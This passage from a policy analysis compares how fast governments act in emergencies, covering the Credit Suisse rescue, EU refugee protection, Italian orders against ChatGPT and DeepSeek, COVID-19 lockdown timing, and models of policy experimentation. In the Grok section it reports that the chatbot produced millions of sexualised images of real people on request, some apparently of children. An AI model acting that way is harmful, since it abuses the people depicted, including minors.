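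The four days slightly understate the length of the response, because the authorities had been in crisis mode since October and had already worked on several options, including a takeover. Emergency law also made up for slow ordinary lawmaking. After an 18-month investigation, the Parliamentary Investigation Committee (2024) concluded that the authorities had applied emergency legislation lawfully and had prevented a global financial crisis. But it found that with a standing state guarantee for loans to failing big banks, the authorities could have stepped in during autumn 2022 without emergency legislation.

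The committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) traces the delay. An international board of financial regulators recommended such a guarantee in 2016, and both FINMA and the SNB wanted one by 2018 at the latest. The Federal Council settled the main points in spring 2022. It sent a bill to parliament in September 2023, just inside the six-month limit, and the bill was still pending in December 2024.

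Parliament had little influence at the time. At a special session in April 2023 the lower house refused to approve CHF 109 billion in federal guarantees, but a small parliamentary delegation had already committed the money, so the refusal had no effect.

The courts have mostly backed the government. The Supreme Court upheld the use of emergency powers (Feller and Frey, *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, 2026). It had earlier dismissed a shareholder's claim for CHF 140,783 (Bundesgericht, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen*, 2025). The state is liable for such measures only after a particularly serious breach of duty. In October 2026 the court held that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled or cut senior managers' bonuses (finews.com, *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut*, 2026), reversing a lower court that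 would have allowed only a temporary suspension.

The bonds are the exception so far. On 1 October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order to write them off. According to the court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, so the bonds' own conditions for a write-off had not occurred. The court also held that wiping out CHF 16.5 billion of other people's property needed a clear basis in a formal law, and that the clause the Federal Council had added on Sunday evening was unconstitutional. FINMA (2025) said it would appeal. About 360 cases with 3,000 complainants are waiting for the outcome. The Supreme Court had still not decided on 22 October 2026, three years and seven months after the weekend, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

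None of this slowed the rescue, because FINMA had made its order enforceable immediately, even if someone appealed. A common worry about emergency powers is that courts act too late to protect people, and here the bondholders have a fair complaint. A similar order against an AI product would be easier to correct, because a ministry that wrongly suspended a chatbot for a month could let it back, whereas the deal that depended on the write-off closed in June 2023.

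### Temporary protection for Ukrainians

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and by the beginning of March more than 650,000 people had arrived in the European Union (European Commission, 2022). Home affairs ministers called for action on 27 February, the Commission made a proposal on 2 March, and the ministers adopted it unanimously on 4 March, when it entered into force (IEU Monitoring; Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision*, 2022). Eight days after the invasion, Ukrainians had a right to live, work and go to school in almost the whole Union without each filing an asylum claim.

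The ministers activated a directive from July 2001 rather than using Article 122. The directive, written after the wars in Yugoslavia, already set out what refugees would get and let ministers activate it by qualified majority. They took only two days to decide after the Commission made its proposal. The directive had gone unused for twenty years. Italy and Malta asked for something like it in 2011, and some politicians called for it in 2015, when more than a million people reached Europe, but the governments never agreed that the condition for using it, a "mass influx", had been met. Having the text ready saves drafting time, but officials must still agree on when to use it.

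In 2015 the EU used another emergency clause, Article 78(3), which covers sudden arrivals of migrants. On 22 September, 13 days after the proposal, ministers decided to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other countries. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Including an earlier decision, the plan was to relocate 160,000 people, but governments relocated fewer than 35,000. The decision came nearly as quickly as in 2022, but a federal system depends on regional or national authorities to carry out decisions, and some of them had been outvoted.

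### Regulators who already have a law

A regulator doesn't have to show that there is an emergency before it acts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has acted against several AI companies under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. Its orders against OpenAI in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025 show how fast a regulator can act.

On 20 March 2023, a bug exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It saw no legal basis for training on personal data, too little information for users and no check on their age. OpenAI cut off access in Italy the next day. In April the Garante listed its requirements, and OpenAI published clearer notices, added an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training,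 and restored the service on 28 April. The order came 120 days after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the AI Act's rules for the same kind of model took effect 32 months after it.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app was the most downloaded in several countries. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what data the company collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, ten days after the release, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data.

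Italy acted first both times, without waiting for Brussels or the other 26 member states, because the GDPR gives each national authority its own power to stop unlawful processing. OpenAI negotiated because it wanted to keep its European customers. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published R1's weights under a licence that let anybody run the model. The order could not affect those copies, and people in Italy could use the same model through an American hosting company.

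American governors used a still simpler power against DeepSeek, their authority over state equipment. Greg Abbott of Texas banned it from government devices on 31 January, 11 days after R1's release, by adding it to a list that began with TikTok. New York followed on 10 February, Virginia on 11 February, and several other states that spring. The governors didn't have to prove that DeepSeek had broken a law, since an employer can decide what goes on its own phones. The bans were quick and cheap, and they protected state data from being sent to China. They had no effect on what DeepSeek built or on what people in those states did with their private phones. A canton could immediately do the same for its hospitals and police.

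### The Grok images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot Grok would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The episode is a useful test because several kinds of authority responded to the same event and one legislature then wrote a new rule. The table counts from 1 January, when the images were already spreading widely.

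| Date (2026) | Day | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 January | 7 | European Commission | Orders X to keep its internal documents about Grok |
| 10 January | 9 | Indonesia | Blocks Grok |
| 12 January | 11 | Ofcom, the British media regulator | Opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | 13 | California's attorney general | Opens an investigation |
| 14 January | 13 | X | Announces limits on editing pictures of real people |
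| 16 January | 15 | California's attorney general | Demands that xAI, Grok's developer, stop |
| 26 January | 25 | European Commission | Opens formal proceedings against X |
| 17 February | 47 | Ireland's data protection authority | Opens an inquiry |
| 7 May | 126 | EU negotiators | Agree on a ban on "nudification" apps |
| 27 July | 207 | EU | The amending law enters into force |
| 2 December | 335 | EU | The ban applies |

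Existing law was faster by about ten months, but most of the early entries are investigations, which leave a company free to carry on. In its letter of 16 January, California only threatened to sue. Indonesia's block was the first measure in the table to bind anyone's conduct toward users, and it came from a central government outside the systems compared here. X changed Grok two days before California's letter, while facing investigations, blocks and bad publicity on several continents, so it is hard to credit any single authority with the change. Reporters found in the following weeks that Grok still made some such pictures.

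Formal proceedings can also take years. The Commission opened its first case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023 and imposed a fine in December 2025. But the Act allows interim orders in urgent cases, which would be faster.

California was lucky that a stricter law on sexually explicit deepfakes had taken effect on 1 January. The EU also had some luck, because the ministers and Parliament were already negotiating the Digital Omnibus and could add the ban to it. Without a suitable bill in progress, the ban would probably have taken much longer than 335 days.

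Unlike an investigation, the new rule covers every company offering such a tool in the EU, including small apps that nobody has investigated, and regulators no longer have to argue that a platform assessed its risks badly. Authorities could begin acting on the Grok images in January because criminal, privacy and platform law already covered part of the abuse. They would have had much less law to apply to AI's ability to break into networks, which AISI measured in April 2026.

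### Would these powers reach a dangerous model?

Suppose the Swiss Federal Council had wanted to act on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Article 185 requires an existing or imminent threat of serious disruption. AISI's result came from a simulated network with no defenders, so officials would have had to argue that real attacks were about to follow. That is harder to argue than the Credit Suisse case, when billions were leaving the bank. The case would be easy after an attack had shut a few Swiss hospitals, but the government would have missed its chance to act beforehand. Acting on test results risks a court finding that there was no emergency. Still, nothing in the text of Article 185 prevents a government from treating a strong test result as an imminent threat, so acting early depends mainly on whether officials are willing to rely on such evidence.

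Emergency orders would also be harder to apply to a foreign AI company than to the banks in March 2023. Credit Suisse and UBS were both Swiss, and Credit Suisse needed money by Monday, which gave the authorities leverage beyond their legal powers. Anthropic is based in San Francisco and needs nothing from the Swiss government. The Federal Council could order Swiss hospitals and power companies to disconnect certain systems or fix known weaknesses within days, and could probably make internet providers block a service, as they already block foreign gambling sites. These defensive measures could help a good deal, but they would not require AI developers in San Francisco to do anything.

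The EU can put more pressure on a foreign developer because the company wants to sell there, but its emergency clauses are poorly suited to an AI emergency. *‘Emergency Powers’ of the European Union*, an article in the journal European Papers, cites a list of five, covering capital movements, sudden arrivals of migrants, state aid, economic difficulties and financial assistance. None deals with a dangerous technology. Article 122 comes closest, but only on the broader reading, which treats a threat to banks or power grids as having significant economic consequences. That reading may become harder to defend if the Court of Justice sides with the Parliament over SAFE. The ministers could also be cautious and leave the matter to the AI Office's own powers.

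Orders that work through the market also do little about models that are not on general sale. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, so a European sales ban would have changed very little. It would also have done little about the unreleased OpenAI prototype that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

The governor of California is the only one of these officials who could send an emergency order directly to the laboratories. The state's emergency statute names cyberterrorism, and during an emergency the governor may use the state's full police power, its general authority to protect public safety. Governors used such powers to close whole industries during the pandemic, but none has used them on an AI developer. A company would very likely go to federal court the same day and argue that the conditions for an emergency were missing or that the order violated its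 constitutional rights. A judge can suspend such an order within days, so it would be less secure than FINMA's was. The shutdown powers that state agencies proposed in November would give the governor a firmer legal basis.

Regulators face the opposite problem, since they can act without an emergency but only to enforce existing rules. Nearly every chatbot processes personal data, so a determined data protection authority could probably find some fault with any of them and use it to stop the service, perhaps for a few weeks. But once the company fixes the privacy problem, as OpenAI did in April 2023, the authority has to let the product back with its abilities unchanged. Nothing Italy's Garante asked for made ChatGPT less capable, and a court would be right to object if the Garante had demanded that. California's lawsuit against OpenAI stretches general laws in a similar way.

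Once a developer has published a model's weights, none of these powers can recall them. The Garante took ten days to issue its order against DeepSeek, about as fast as any regulator has moved on AI, and R1 was free to download throughout that time.

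## Pandemics as a test of federal speed

In the spring of 2020, governments in Europe and the United States made their largest recent use of emergency powers, closing schools, shops and borders within a few weeks to slow COVID-19. Some thirty European countries and all fifty American states faced the same fast-growing threat in the same month. Researchers have recorded the day each government acted, which allows an unusually close comparison of federal and centralised countries.

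### What a few days cost

Each infected person infects others, so an uncontrolled epidemic grows exponentially. If infections double every D days, a government that waits t days faces 2^(t/D) times as many. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that COVID-19 cases doubled about every three days without intervention and about every nine days with social distancing.

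| Delay | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.6 times as many infections | 1.2 times |
| 7 days | 5 times | 1.7 times |
| 14 days | 25 times | 2.9 times |

If infections double every three days, 100 become about 500 after one week and 2,500 after two. The second week of waiting therefore adds five times as many infections as the first, whereas with steady growth, such as 100 cases a day, both weeks add the same number.

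Officials also see an epidemic late. If infections double every three days and take ten days to reach the official figures, the true number is about ten times the published one. If officials then spend three days consulting regional governments, infections double again in that time.

### European countries in March 2020

The table shows when seven governments announced that most shops in the country would close.

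| Country | Division of power | Announced in March 2020 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Unitary, with strong regions | 11 | National government |
| Austria | Federal | 13 | Federal government |
| France | Unitary | 14 | National government |
| Spain | Unitary, with strong regions | 14 | National government |
| Germany | Federal | 16 | Chancellor and 16 state premiers |
| Switzerland | Federal | 16 | Federal Council |
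| United Kingdom | Unitary, with devolved governments | 23 | Prime minister, alongside the devolved governments |

The three federal countries are in the middle of the list. But dates alone are a crude measure of speed, because the virus reached Italy well before it reached Austria.

In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) studied up to 31 European countries. They counted how many confirmed COVID-19 cases each country had when it announced school closures or a national lockdown, and also how many days had passed since its first case. Federal countries, and countries with powerful regions, had more cases before they acted than centralised countries of similar population. The estimate was more precise for powerful regions than for formal federalism.

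This is the best statistical evidence that dividing power slows a government down, but it is fairly weak. The article counted only Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland as federal. All four are rich countries with effective administrations, and countries with effective administrations were also slower to act. A government effectiveness score one standard deviation higher went with nearly three times as many cases at the time of school closure, and higher trust between citizens went with an even larger increase. The article's models that test several explanations at once leave out federalism, so they can't show whether Germany was slow because it is federal or because it is a rich, high-trust country. Toshkov and his co-authors describe their results as associations, not causes.

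The difference between two unitary countries shows that factors other than federalism matter a lot. The Netherlands had more than 1,100 confirmed cases when it announced school closures on 15 March, while Slovakia had fewer than 50 when it announced them on 12 March. Carroll told Leiden University (2020) that the team first suspected weaker hospitals had made some countries more cautious, but accounting for hospital beds and intensive care units hardly changed the result. His colleague Yesilkagit suggested that politicians may find it harder to impose restrictions on citizens who trust them.

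Toshkov and colleagues also found that countries that scored higher on an international index of readiness for health emergencies acted later. The index ranked the United States first and Britain second in 2019. The researchers suspect that a reputation for competence gave governments false confidence that they could deal with the consequences later.

Countries with coalition governments, minority governments or two-chamber parliaments were not significantly slower to respond to Covid-19. Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts some delay in such systems, but most governments used emergency measures that moved decisions into the cabinet. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer conclude more generally from the existing studies that political science theories explain very little of how European democracies responded to the first wave.

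Federal countries also differed from one another. Hegele and Schnabel (2021), in *Federalism and the management of the COVID-19 crisis*, found considerable variation among Austria, Germany and Switzerland in whether the centre or the regions decided, and whether governments decided alone or together. Existing legal powers explain part of the variation, and political and economic conditions also mattered, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *Dr. Johanna Schnabel zum Management der Corona-Krise im Föderalismus* (2021).

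Austria's federal government decided for the whole country. In Germany, the Länder (states) issued most of the orders, and the chancellor met their premiers by video to agree on a common approach. *COVID-19 and Territorial Policy Dynamics in Western Europe* describes the German federal government as a coordinator and mediator. The seventeen governments reached agreement within days, and a state could act without waiting for the others. Bavaria announced its own stay-at-home rules on 20 March, and two days later all the Länder agreed to limit contacts.

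In *The responses of multi-level states to the crisis of Covid-19*, Toubeau points out that federal Switzerland centralised much as unitary France did. Among countries whose regions controlled health policy, Italy centralised and the United Kingdom failed to coordinate. He concludes that institutional design alone cannot explain the differences.

### Fifty governors, two days apart

President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020 but left decisions about closures to the states. Adolph and colleagues recorded when each governor announced five kinds of measure between 26 February, when the virus was first reported to be spreading within the United States, and 23 March. No state announced any of these before 10 March. By 23 March, 48 states had closed their schools, 44 had limited gatherings, and 42 had restricted restaurants. Only 17 had closed non-essential businesses, and 13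 had ordered people to stay at home.

The states acted very fast for fifty separate governments. Governors could use emergency powers they already had under state law, so they didn't have to call legislatures into session. Most of the response time passed before the first state acted, while all the states had the same information and were waiting.

The strongest predictor of who moved first was the governor's party. Other things being equal, Republican governors announced each measure about two days later than Democrats. Low population density was associated with a delay of 1.1 days. States where no neighbour had acted moved 0.9 days later than states where half had, although the evidence for this effect was weaker. The number of confirmed cases in the state made a difference of less than half a day. Kentucky and Tennessee, which share a border, reported their first cases one day apart. Kentucky's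 Democratic governor declared an emergency at once and closed restaurants ten days later. Tennessee's Republican governor took a week to declare an emergency and closed restaurants on 22 March, more than two weeks after the first case.

At the fastest growth rate, a two-day delay means 59% more infections at the peak. The real effect was probably smaller because, as *Interdependent program evaluation* notes, people were moving around less before governments ordered them to. The federal structure allowed the timing of state orders to differ by party, but it also limited the damage. If the whole country had waited for a president who was still claiming on 15 March that the epidemic was under control, the early states would have lost time too.

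### Switzerland, spring 2020

Swiss voters approved the Epidemics Act in 2013, and it took effect in 2016. The Act sets out in advance how authority shifts from the cantons to the Federal Council as an epidemic worsens.

| Situation under the Act | Who decides | In force for COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Mainly the cantons | Until 28 February 2020, and again from 1 April 2022 |
| Special | The Federal Council may order national measures after consulting the cantons | 28 February to 16 March 2020, and 19 June 2020 to 31 March 2022 |
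| Extraordinary | The Federal Council may order national measures in any field without consulting them | 16 March to 19 June 2020 |

Switzerland confirmed its first case on 25 February. Three days later the Federal Council declared the special situation and banned events with more than 1,000 people. On 16 March, 20 days after the first case, it declared the extraordinary situation, which put the country under central rule, and closed shops, restaurants and leisure facilities. Freiburghaus, Mueller and Vatter (2021), in *Switzerland*, call this "overnight centralization" in one of the world's most federal countries.

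Some cantons had wanted to go faster. Ticino, which borders the hard-hit Italian region of Lombardy, had declared its own emergency on 11 March. After 16 March the federal government overruled cantons that went beyond the national rules, including Uri, which had ordered a lockdown, and Ticino, which had restricted the movements of elderly people (Mavrot and Sager, 2023, *Blame-Avoidance and Fragmented Crisis Management during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Switzerland*). On 22 March Ticino also closed non-essential industry. Five days later the Federal Council gave way and let cantons apply for temporary stricter rules in exceptional cases. The federal government had brought most of the country up to one standard within hours, but for a few days it also held back Ticino, the canton that needed to move fastest.

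The cantonal governments reviewed the first wave in a joint report in December 2020. They accepted that the centralisation was legal but complained that it was "drastically limiting the cantons' leeway". In their view, the federal government consulted them only as a formality, after it had already made its decisions. They still had to enforce those decisions and explain them to the public, often with almost no notice.

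### The second wave that autumn

On 19 June 2020 Switzerland returned to the special situation, and the cantons regained much of their power over health measures. The Federal Council could still impose national rules, but it had to consult the cantons first. During October, confirmed cases rose from about 500 a day to more than 8,000, doubling every week.

The federal government made masks compulsory in indoor public places on 18 October. Ten days later it closed nightclubs and limited gatherings but left restaurants and shops open, arguing that the cantons were better placed to choose restrictions for their own situations. Geneva closed its restaurants and non-essential shops on 2 November, and other French-speaking cantons closed their restaurants within days, but most German-speaking cantons did not. By early December many cantons were asking the federal government to act, while the federal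 health minister was calling on the worst-affected cantons to do so themselves.

On 8 December the federal government ordered restaurants to close at 7 p.m. Several French-speaking cantons had already faced the political consequences of closing theirs in November and were about to reopen them, so they felt punished twice. The government closed restaurants nationwide on 22 December and shops on 18 January 2021, 82 days after the October measures. In the spring, it had closed both 20 days after the first case.

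Mavrot and Sager attribute the delay to the wish to avoid blame. In March, voters were shocked and nearly every country was imposing similar measures. By autumn, people were tired of restrictions, businesses were pressing for exceptions, and whoever closed the restaurants would be blamed for it. The federal government and the cantons therefore each had a reason to leave the decision to the other. A canton that wanted to act had to consult local employers and unions, draft the rules and prepare its officials, work that could be wasted if the federal government imposed something else the next week. The cantons also had little experience because the federal government had run the first wave.

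Switzerland recorded about 1,700 COVID-19 deaths by the end of June 2020 and roughly 7,500 between October and the end of February 2021. An evaluation that the Federal Office of Public Health commissioned from the research firm Interface, published in 2022, judged most of the authorities' measures appropriate and timely but found that they had reacted too late in autumn 2020. When the Omicron variant arrived in late 2021, the cantons and the federal government again waited for each other, though for a shorter time. Most cantons had asked for tighter rules by 15 December, and national rules followed on the 20th.

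Returning power to the 26 cantons may have cost thousands of lives in the second wave, but observers disagree about how well federalism worked. Swissinfo's *How Covid-19 is crash-testing Swiss federalism* reported in the autumn of 2020 that Switzerland was among the countries hardest hit and that critics blamed inconsistent cantonal rules. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, records similar complaints about a slow system and a "patchwork" of rules, but adds that targeted local measures also worked. In *The pandemic as a federal learning curve*, the think tank Avenir Suisse says it believes that federalism passed the test. It points to the schools, which most cantons kept open after the first wave with their own testing programmes. In the autumn of 2021, Zug and Graubünden were the only cantons to test pupils twice a week.

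Unitary governments also acted late in the autumn of 2020. Scientists advising the British government recommended a short lockdown on 21 September, and England's second lockdown began on 5 November, 45 days later. Toshkov and colleagues note that several eastern European governments that had acted early in March became overconfident and delayed new restrictions, with grave results. Tiredness and fear of blame can slow any government, but the Swiss system made the delay worse because both the federal government and the cantons could act and neither was clearly responsible. The Federal Council had the legal power to impose a national lockdown in October, so the law did not prevent one.

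### Neighbours who do not coordinate

EU member states are mainly responsible for their own health policy, and in March 2020 they at first acted against one another. Austria introduced checks on its border with Italy on 11 March. Denmark, Poland and Czechia closed their borders to most foreigners over the next few days, and Germany began checks on its borders with five neighbours on 16 March. Lorries queued for tens of kilometres on the motorway from Germany into Poland. France and Germany also restricted exports of masks, even to Italy.

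The EU fixed some of this fairly quickly. On 15 March the Commission required a permit for exports of protective equipment to countries outside the Union, which gave member states a reason to lift their own bans. On 23 March, twelve days after Austria's checks began, it asked member states to set up "green lanes" where lorries could cross a border within 15 minutes. But the Commission could only issue guidelines on the borders, and internal checks continued for months.

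Open borders also did harm when neighbours chose different policies. *Does high COVID-19 spread impact neighbouring countries?* estimates that weaker control of the virus in Northern Ireland caused 7,186 to 9,611 cases in the five border counties of the Republic during the pandemic's first year, or 26–35% of cases there but only 3–4% of cases in the Republic as a whole.

Holtz, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Interdependence and the cost of uncoordinated responses to COVID-19*, found that one American state's orders also changed behaviour in states far away. They combined location data from more than 27 million mobile devices with Facebook friendships among 220 million people, and compared 2,502 counties before and after their governments ordered people to stay at home. Four results bear on coordination:

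- When one county ordered people to stay at home and another did not, travel from the first to the second rose by 0.55%. When both did, travel between them fell by 0.51%.
- When all the states to which a state was connected by travel or friendship issued orders, the state's own residents visited 13% fewer places.
- It took only about a third of those connected states to cut movement as much as the state's own order did.
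- Florida's movement responded most to New York's order, although the two are more than 1,000 kilometres apart.

With these spillovers, a cautious state gets some benefit from its neighbours' orders without bearing their burden, but it needs stricter rules to reach the same level of safety if a neighbour is careless. In a small model by Holtz and colleagues, each state weighs the burden of its own restrictions against missing its target for movement. With spillovers as large as those they measured, states that decided separately did up to 69% worse on this combined score than states that coordinated. The 69% is an upper limit from a model in which restrictions are very burdensome, and the data behind it cover movement, not infections or deaths. The measured third is more dependable, although it rests on assumptions that the researchers could not fully test.

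A country that leaves lockdown early can also undo other countries' progress against the virus. Ruktanonchai (2020) used data from Vodafone and Google to simulate how the virus would spread across Europe if countries lifted restrictions at different times. If France alone had lifted them in mid-April while the rest of Europe waited, a second epidemic would have come 35 days earlier. The effect was this large because France is well connected to other countries and had cut movement sharply. It was slight when smaller, less connected countries left early.

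Ruktanonchai and his co-authors also ran 1,200 simulations in which countries alternated between lockdown and normal life. In the most striking case, four three-week lockdowns ended local transmission across Europe in 90% of runs if all countries locked down together, but in only 5% if half were locked down at any one time. The simulations leave out infections from other continents, so real countries would not have eliminated the virus this way. They show how much timing could matter when every country spends the same amount of time in lockdown.

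### American cities in 1918

During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the federal government left most decisions to the cities, and some acted much earlier in their outbreaks than others. Philadelphia reported its first civilian cases on 17 September, held a large parade on 28 September and banned public gatherings on 3 October. St. Louis reported its first civilian cases on 5 October and closed schools, theatres and churches two days later. The weekly death rate peaked at about 250 per 100,000 people in Philadelphia and, two months later, at about 50 per 100,000 in St. Louis.

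*Public health interventions and epidemic intensity during the 1918 influenza pandemic* (Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch, 2007) compared 17 US cities. Cities that introduced several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as those that did not. The difference in total deaths was smaller, around 20%, and less certain. The paper estimated that the epidemic could double three to five times in the 14 days that separated St. Louis's response from Philadelphia's.

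That same year, Howard Markel and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of 43 cities. They counted the days from when deaths from influenza and pneumonia reached twice their normal level until the city's first measure, which comes close to the definition of response time used for AI. Cities that acted sooner reached their peak later and had somewhat lower peaks and fewer deaths overall. Response time correlated modestly with peak deaths (0.31) and total deaths (0.37).

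In a 2020 reanalysis, the economist Robert Barro found that the measures lowered the peak death rate relative to the average but had little measurable effect on total deaths, perhaps because cities kept them in place for only about a month. Comparing cities is also difficult because the virus reached the east coast first, which gave cities further west more warning. 1918 was still a success for local government, because St. Louis could protect its residents without persuading Philadelphia or Washington to do anything.

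### Would the same speed help with AI?

Judging by doubling time alone, governments have more time to respond to frontier AI models than to a virus. Republican governors' two-day lag equaled two-thirds of a doubling at the epidemic's fastest pace. At METR's latest doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, the same growth takes about ten weeks. A government that reacted to a new AI capability as fast as the Swiss reacted to their first case would be early by almost any standard.

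However, AI models that can complete longer tasks do not necessarily cause more harm, and a dangerous ability can reach new users faster than it improves. A virus has to pass from person to person to get from Milan to Zurich, but anyone in Zurich can download a published model within hours. Governments that lifted a lockdown too early in 2020 could impose another, but they cannot recall published model weights.

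The other large difference is geography. Infection is local at first and spreads by contact, so Lombardy's hospitals gave Bern some warning, and a city that closed its schools protected its own residents. OpenAI or Anthropic can offer a new model in St. Louis and Philadelphia on the same day, so no city sees the danger weeks before the others. The experience of 1918 still supports local defence. A canton that repairs the weaknesses in its hospitals' networks before its neighbours do will make its own patients safer.

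In one respect, regulating AI is easier than slowing an epidemic. Slowing an epidemic meant changing the daily habits of millions of people in every jurisdiction, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models. One government with authority over those companies could do what took dozens of governments in March 2020. But a city or canton without such authority has much less influence than St. Louis had.

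Governments' speed in March 2020 also depended on things that AI policy mostly lacks. Countries published case numbers daily, and television showed overcrowded wards in Italy. Nearly every government had a law that named epidemics and said who could act. Officials who wanted to stop a model because of AISI's test results would have no comparable images to show the public and, in most places, no law that said who could act.

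Autumn 2020 is probably the closer parallel. The threat came back after people had grown tired of it, the drawbacks of acting were obvious, and success would have been invisible. Adolph and colleagues observe that the public may see a measure as an overreaction precisely where it has worked. Officials who delay a model that then harms nobody will face the same complaint, perhaps every few months. In the EU, the AI Office and national governments would also share the decision, and each could reasonably expect the other to act first.

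## Experiments and copying between jurisdictions

In March 2020, governments that responded to COVID-19 a little later could first see what happened to their neighbours. Supporters of federalism expect states to learn from each other's laws in the same way. If fifty states write different AI rules, one may find a good rule that the others can copy. After a capability jump, this helps only if states try different things, produce evidence and copy what works before newer models make the evidence obsolete.

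### The case for states as laboratories

The comparison with laboratories comes from Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court. Oklahoma had forbidden anyone to open an ice plant without a state licence, and in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932) the Court struck the law down. Brandeis dissented, arguing that judges should leave states room to try such laws because "a single courageous State" could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

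The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that good decisions depend on knowledge of local circumstances, which no central office can collect. He was defending markets against central planning, but advocates of local government use the same argument. In 1972 the economist Wallace Oates named "greater experimentation and innovation" as one of three main benefits of decentralisation, according to Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007). Oates later surveyed research on what he called "laboratory federalism" in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999).

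The argument needs five premises:

1. Nobody knows in advance which rule will work best.
2. Governments that know their own local conditions will try different rules.
3. A bad rule harms only the place that tries it.
4. Other governments can see the results and work out what caused them.
5. They copy successes soon enough for the copying to matter.

Few dispute that lawmakers are uncertain about AI. Hayek's point about local knowledge is weaker for AI than for schools. Zurich knows its own hospitals better than Bern does, but it knows no more than Bern about what a model trained in San Francisco can do. Brandeis's claim that a state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country" also holds for only some AI rules. Bad software in a state's welfare office harms that state's own residents, but if the state lets a developer test models carelessly, the harm can fall on a company in another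 country.

Cai and Treisman add that a country doesn't need federalism to run local experiments, because a central government can try a policy in a few places first. A 2003 survey counted well over 100 such pilots in Britain within five years, including payments in 15 areas to keep teenagers in school. In their model, where politicians compete for votes, a central government usually runs at least as many local experiments as separate local governments do.

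### Why governments wait for someone else to try

Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that governments have little reason to experiment first, because the state that does so bears any loss alone, while others copy its successes without having shared the risk.

Clowney (2011), in *Property in Law*, imagines a reform with an even chance of bringing a state $20 billion or costing it $1 billion. The expected gain is $9.5 billion, yet Clowney predicts that no state will try it, because rivals would copy a success and take most of the profit. His numbers don't quite support that, since the first state breaks even on average if it keeps only 5% of the $20 billion. But a state that waits can share in a success without risking the $1 billion loss, so each state would still prefer another to go first, and they may all wait.

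Rose-Ackerman's other argument is that politicians who are likely to be re-elected have little to gain from risky laws. Suppose a legislator has a 99% chance of re-election, and backing a bold law is equally likely to push that chance up or down by ten points. Because the chance cannot exceed 100%, the legislator can gain at most one point but could lose ten. Many legislators are in a similar position, since American state legislators who run again win more than 90% of the time.

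In a 2009 article, the legal scholars Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy looked at how easily governments can copy one another. A country without computerised banking cannot copy a payroll reform that depends on it, but American states are similar enough to borrow most laws easily. Easy copying spreads good ideas, but it also makes it more attractive for a government to wait for others to try them first.

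States do experiment first, even though others can copy them. In 1995 Delaware changed its law to allow long-lasting family trusts, to remain a leading state for trust business. By the end of 2005, seventeen other states had done something similar, and Delaware had still come out ahead, as Clowney concedes. Interest groups also do much of the work of inventing policies. They draft model bills and offer them to many legislatures, so the first state needn't start from nothing. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) lists officials, activists and business people among those who carry ideas across state lines. The free-rider argument is a better reason to expect too little experimentation than none at all.

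### Two districts choosing what to test

In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) asked whether governments that do experiment will choose policies that others can learn from. Their model has two districts and three stages.

1. Each district picks a policy to test from a line of possible policies. Each has its own favourite point on the line.
2. Each decides whether to pay a cost *k* to experiment. An experiment succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth 1.
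3. Both see the results. Each then adopts its own policy or its neighbour's, and loses something if the policy is far from its favourite.

Take *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3. A district on its own would experiment, because the expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost.

If a neighbour is testing the same policy, the district can copy a success, so its own experiment matters only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. That happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25, which is less than the cost of 0.3, so the district waits. This leaves the two districts worse off together, because a second experiment would benefit both of them, for a total of 0.5.

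Different tastes reduce the temptation to wait. Let *d* be how much worse the neighbour's policy suits the district than its own does. If both experiments succeed, which happens with probability *p*², the district saves *d* by having a successful policy of its own. It therefore experiments if

*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*²*d* ≥ *k*

With the numbers above, *d* has to be at least 0.2.

If the districts' preferred policies are closer than that, each can push the other into experimenting by testing something the other dislikes. Suppose their preferred policies are 50 points apart and a district's loss grows with the square of a policy's distance from its preferred one, so that the loss is 0.125 at 50 points and 0.5 at 100. The most useful pair of tests would be 25 points apart, with each district moving towards the other. In the model's equilibrium the tests are 80 points apart, because each district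 moves 15 points beyond its own preferred policy, away from the other. Both would do better if each tested its preferred policy, but neither can rely on the other to experiment. If the districts are even more alike, only one experiments.

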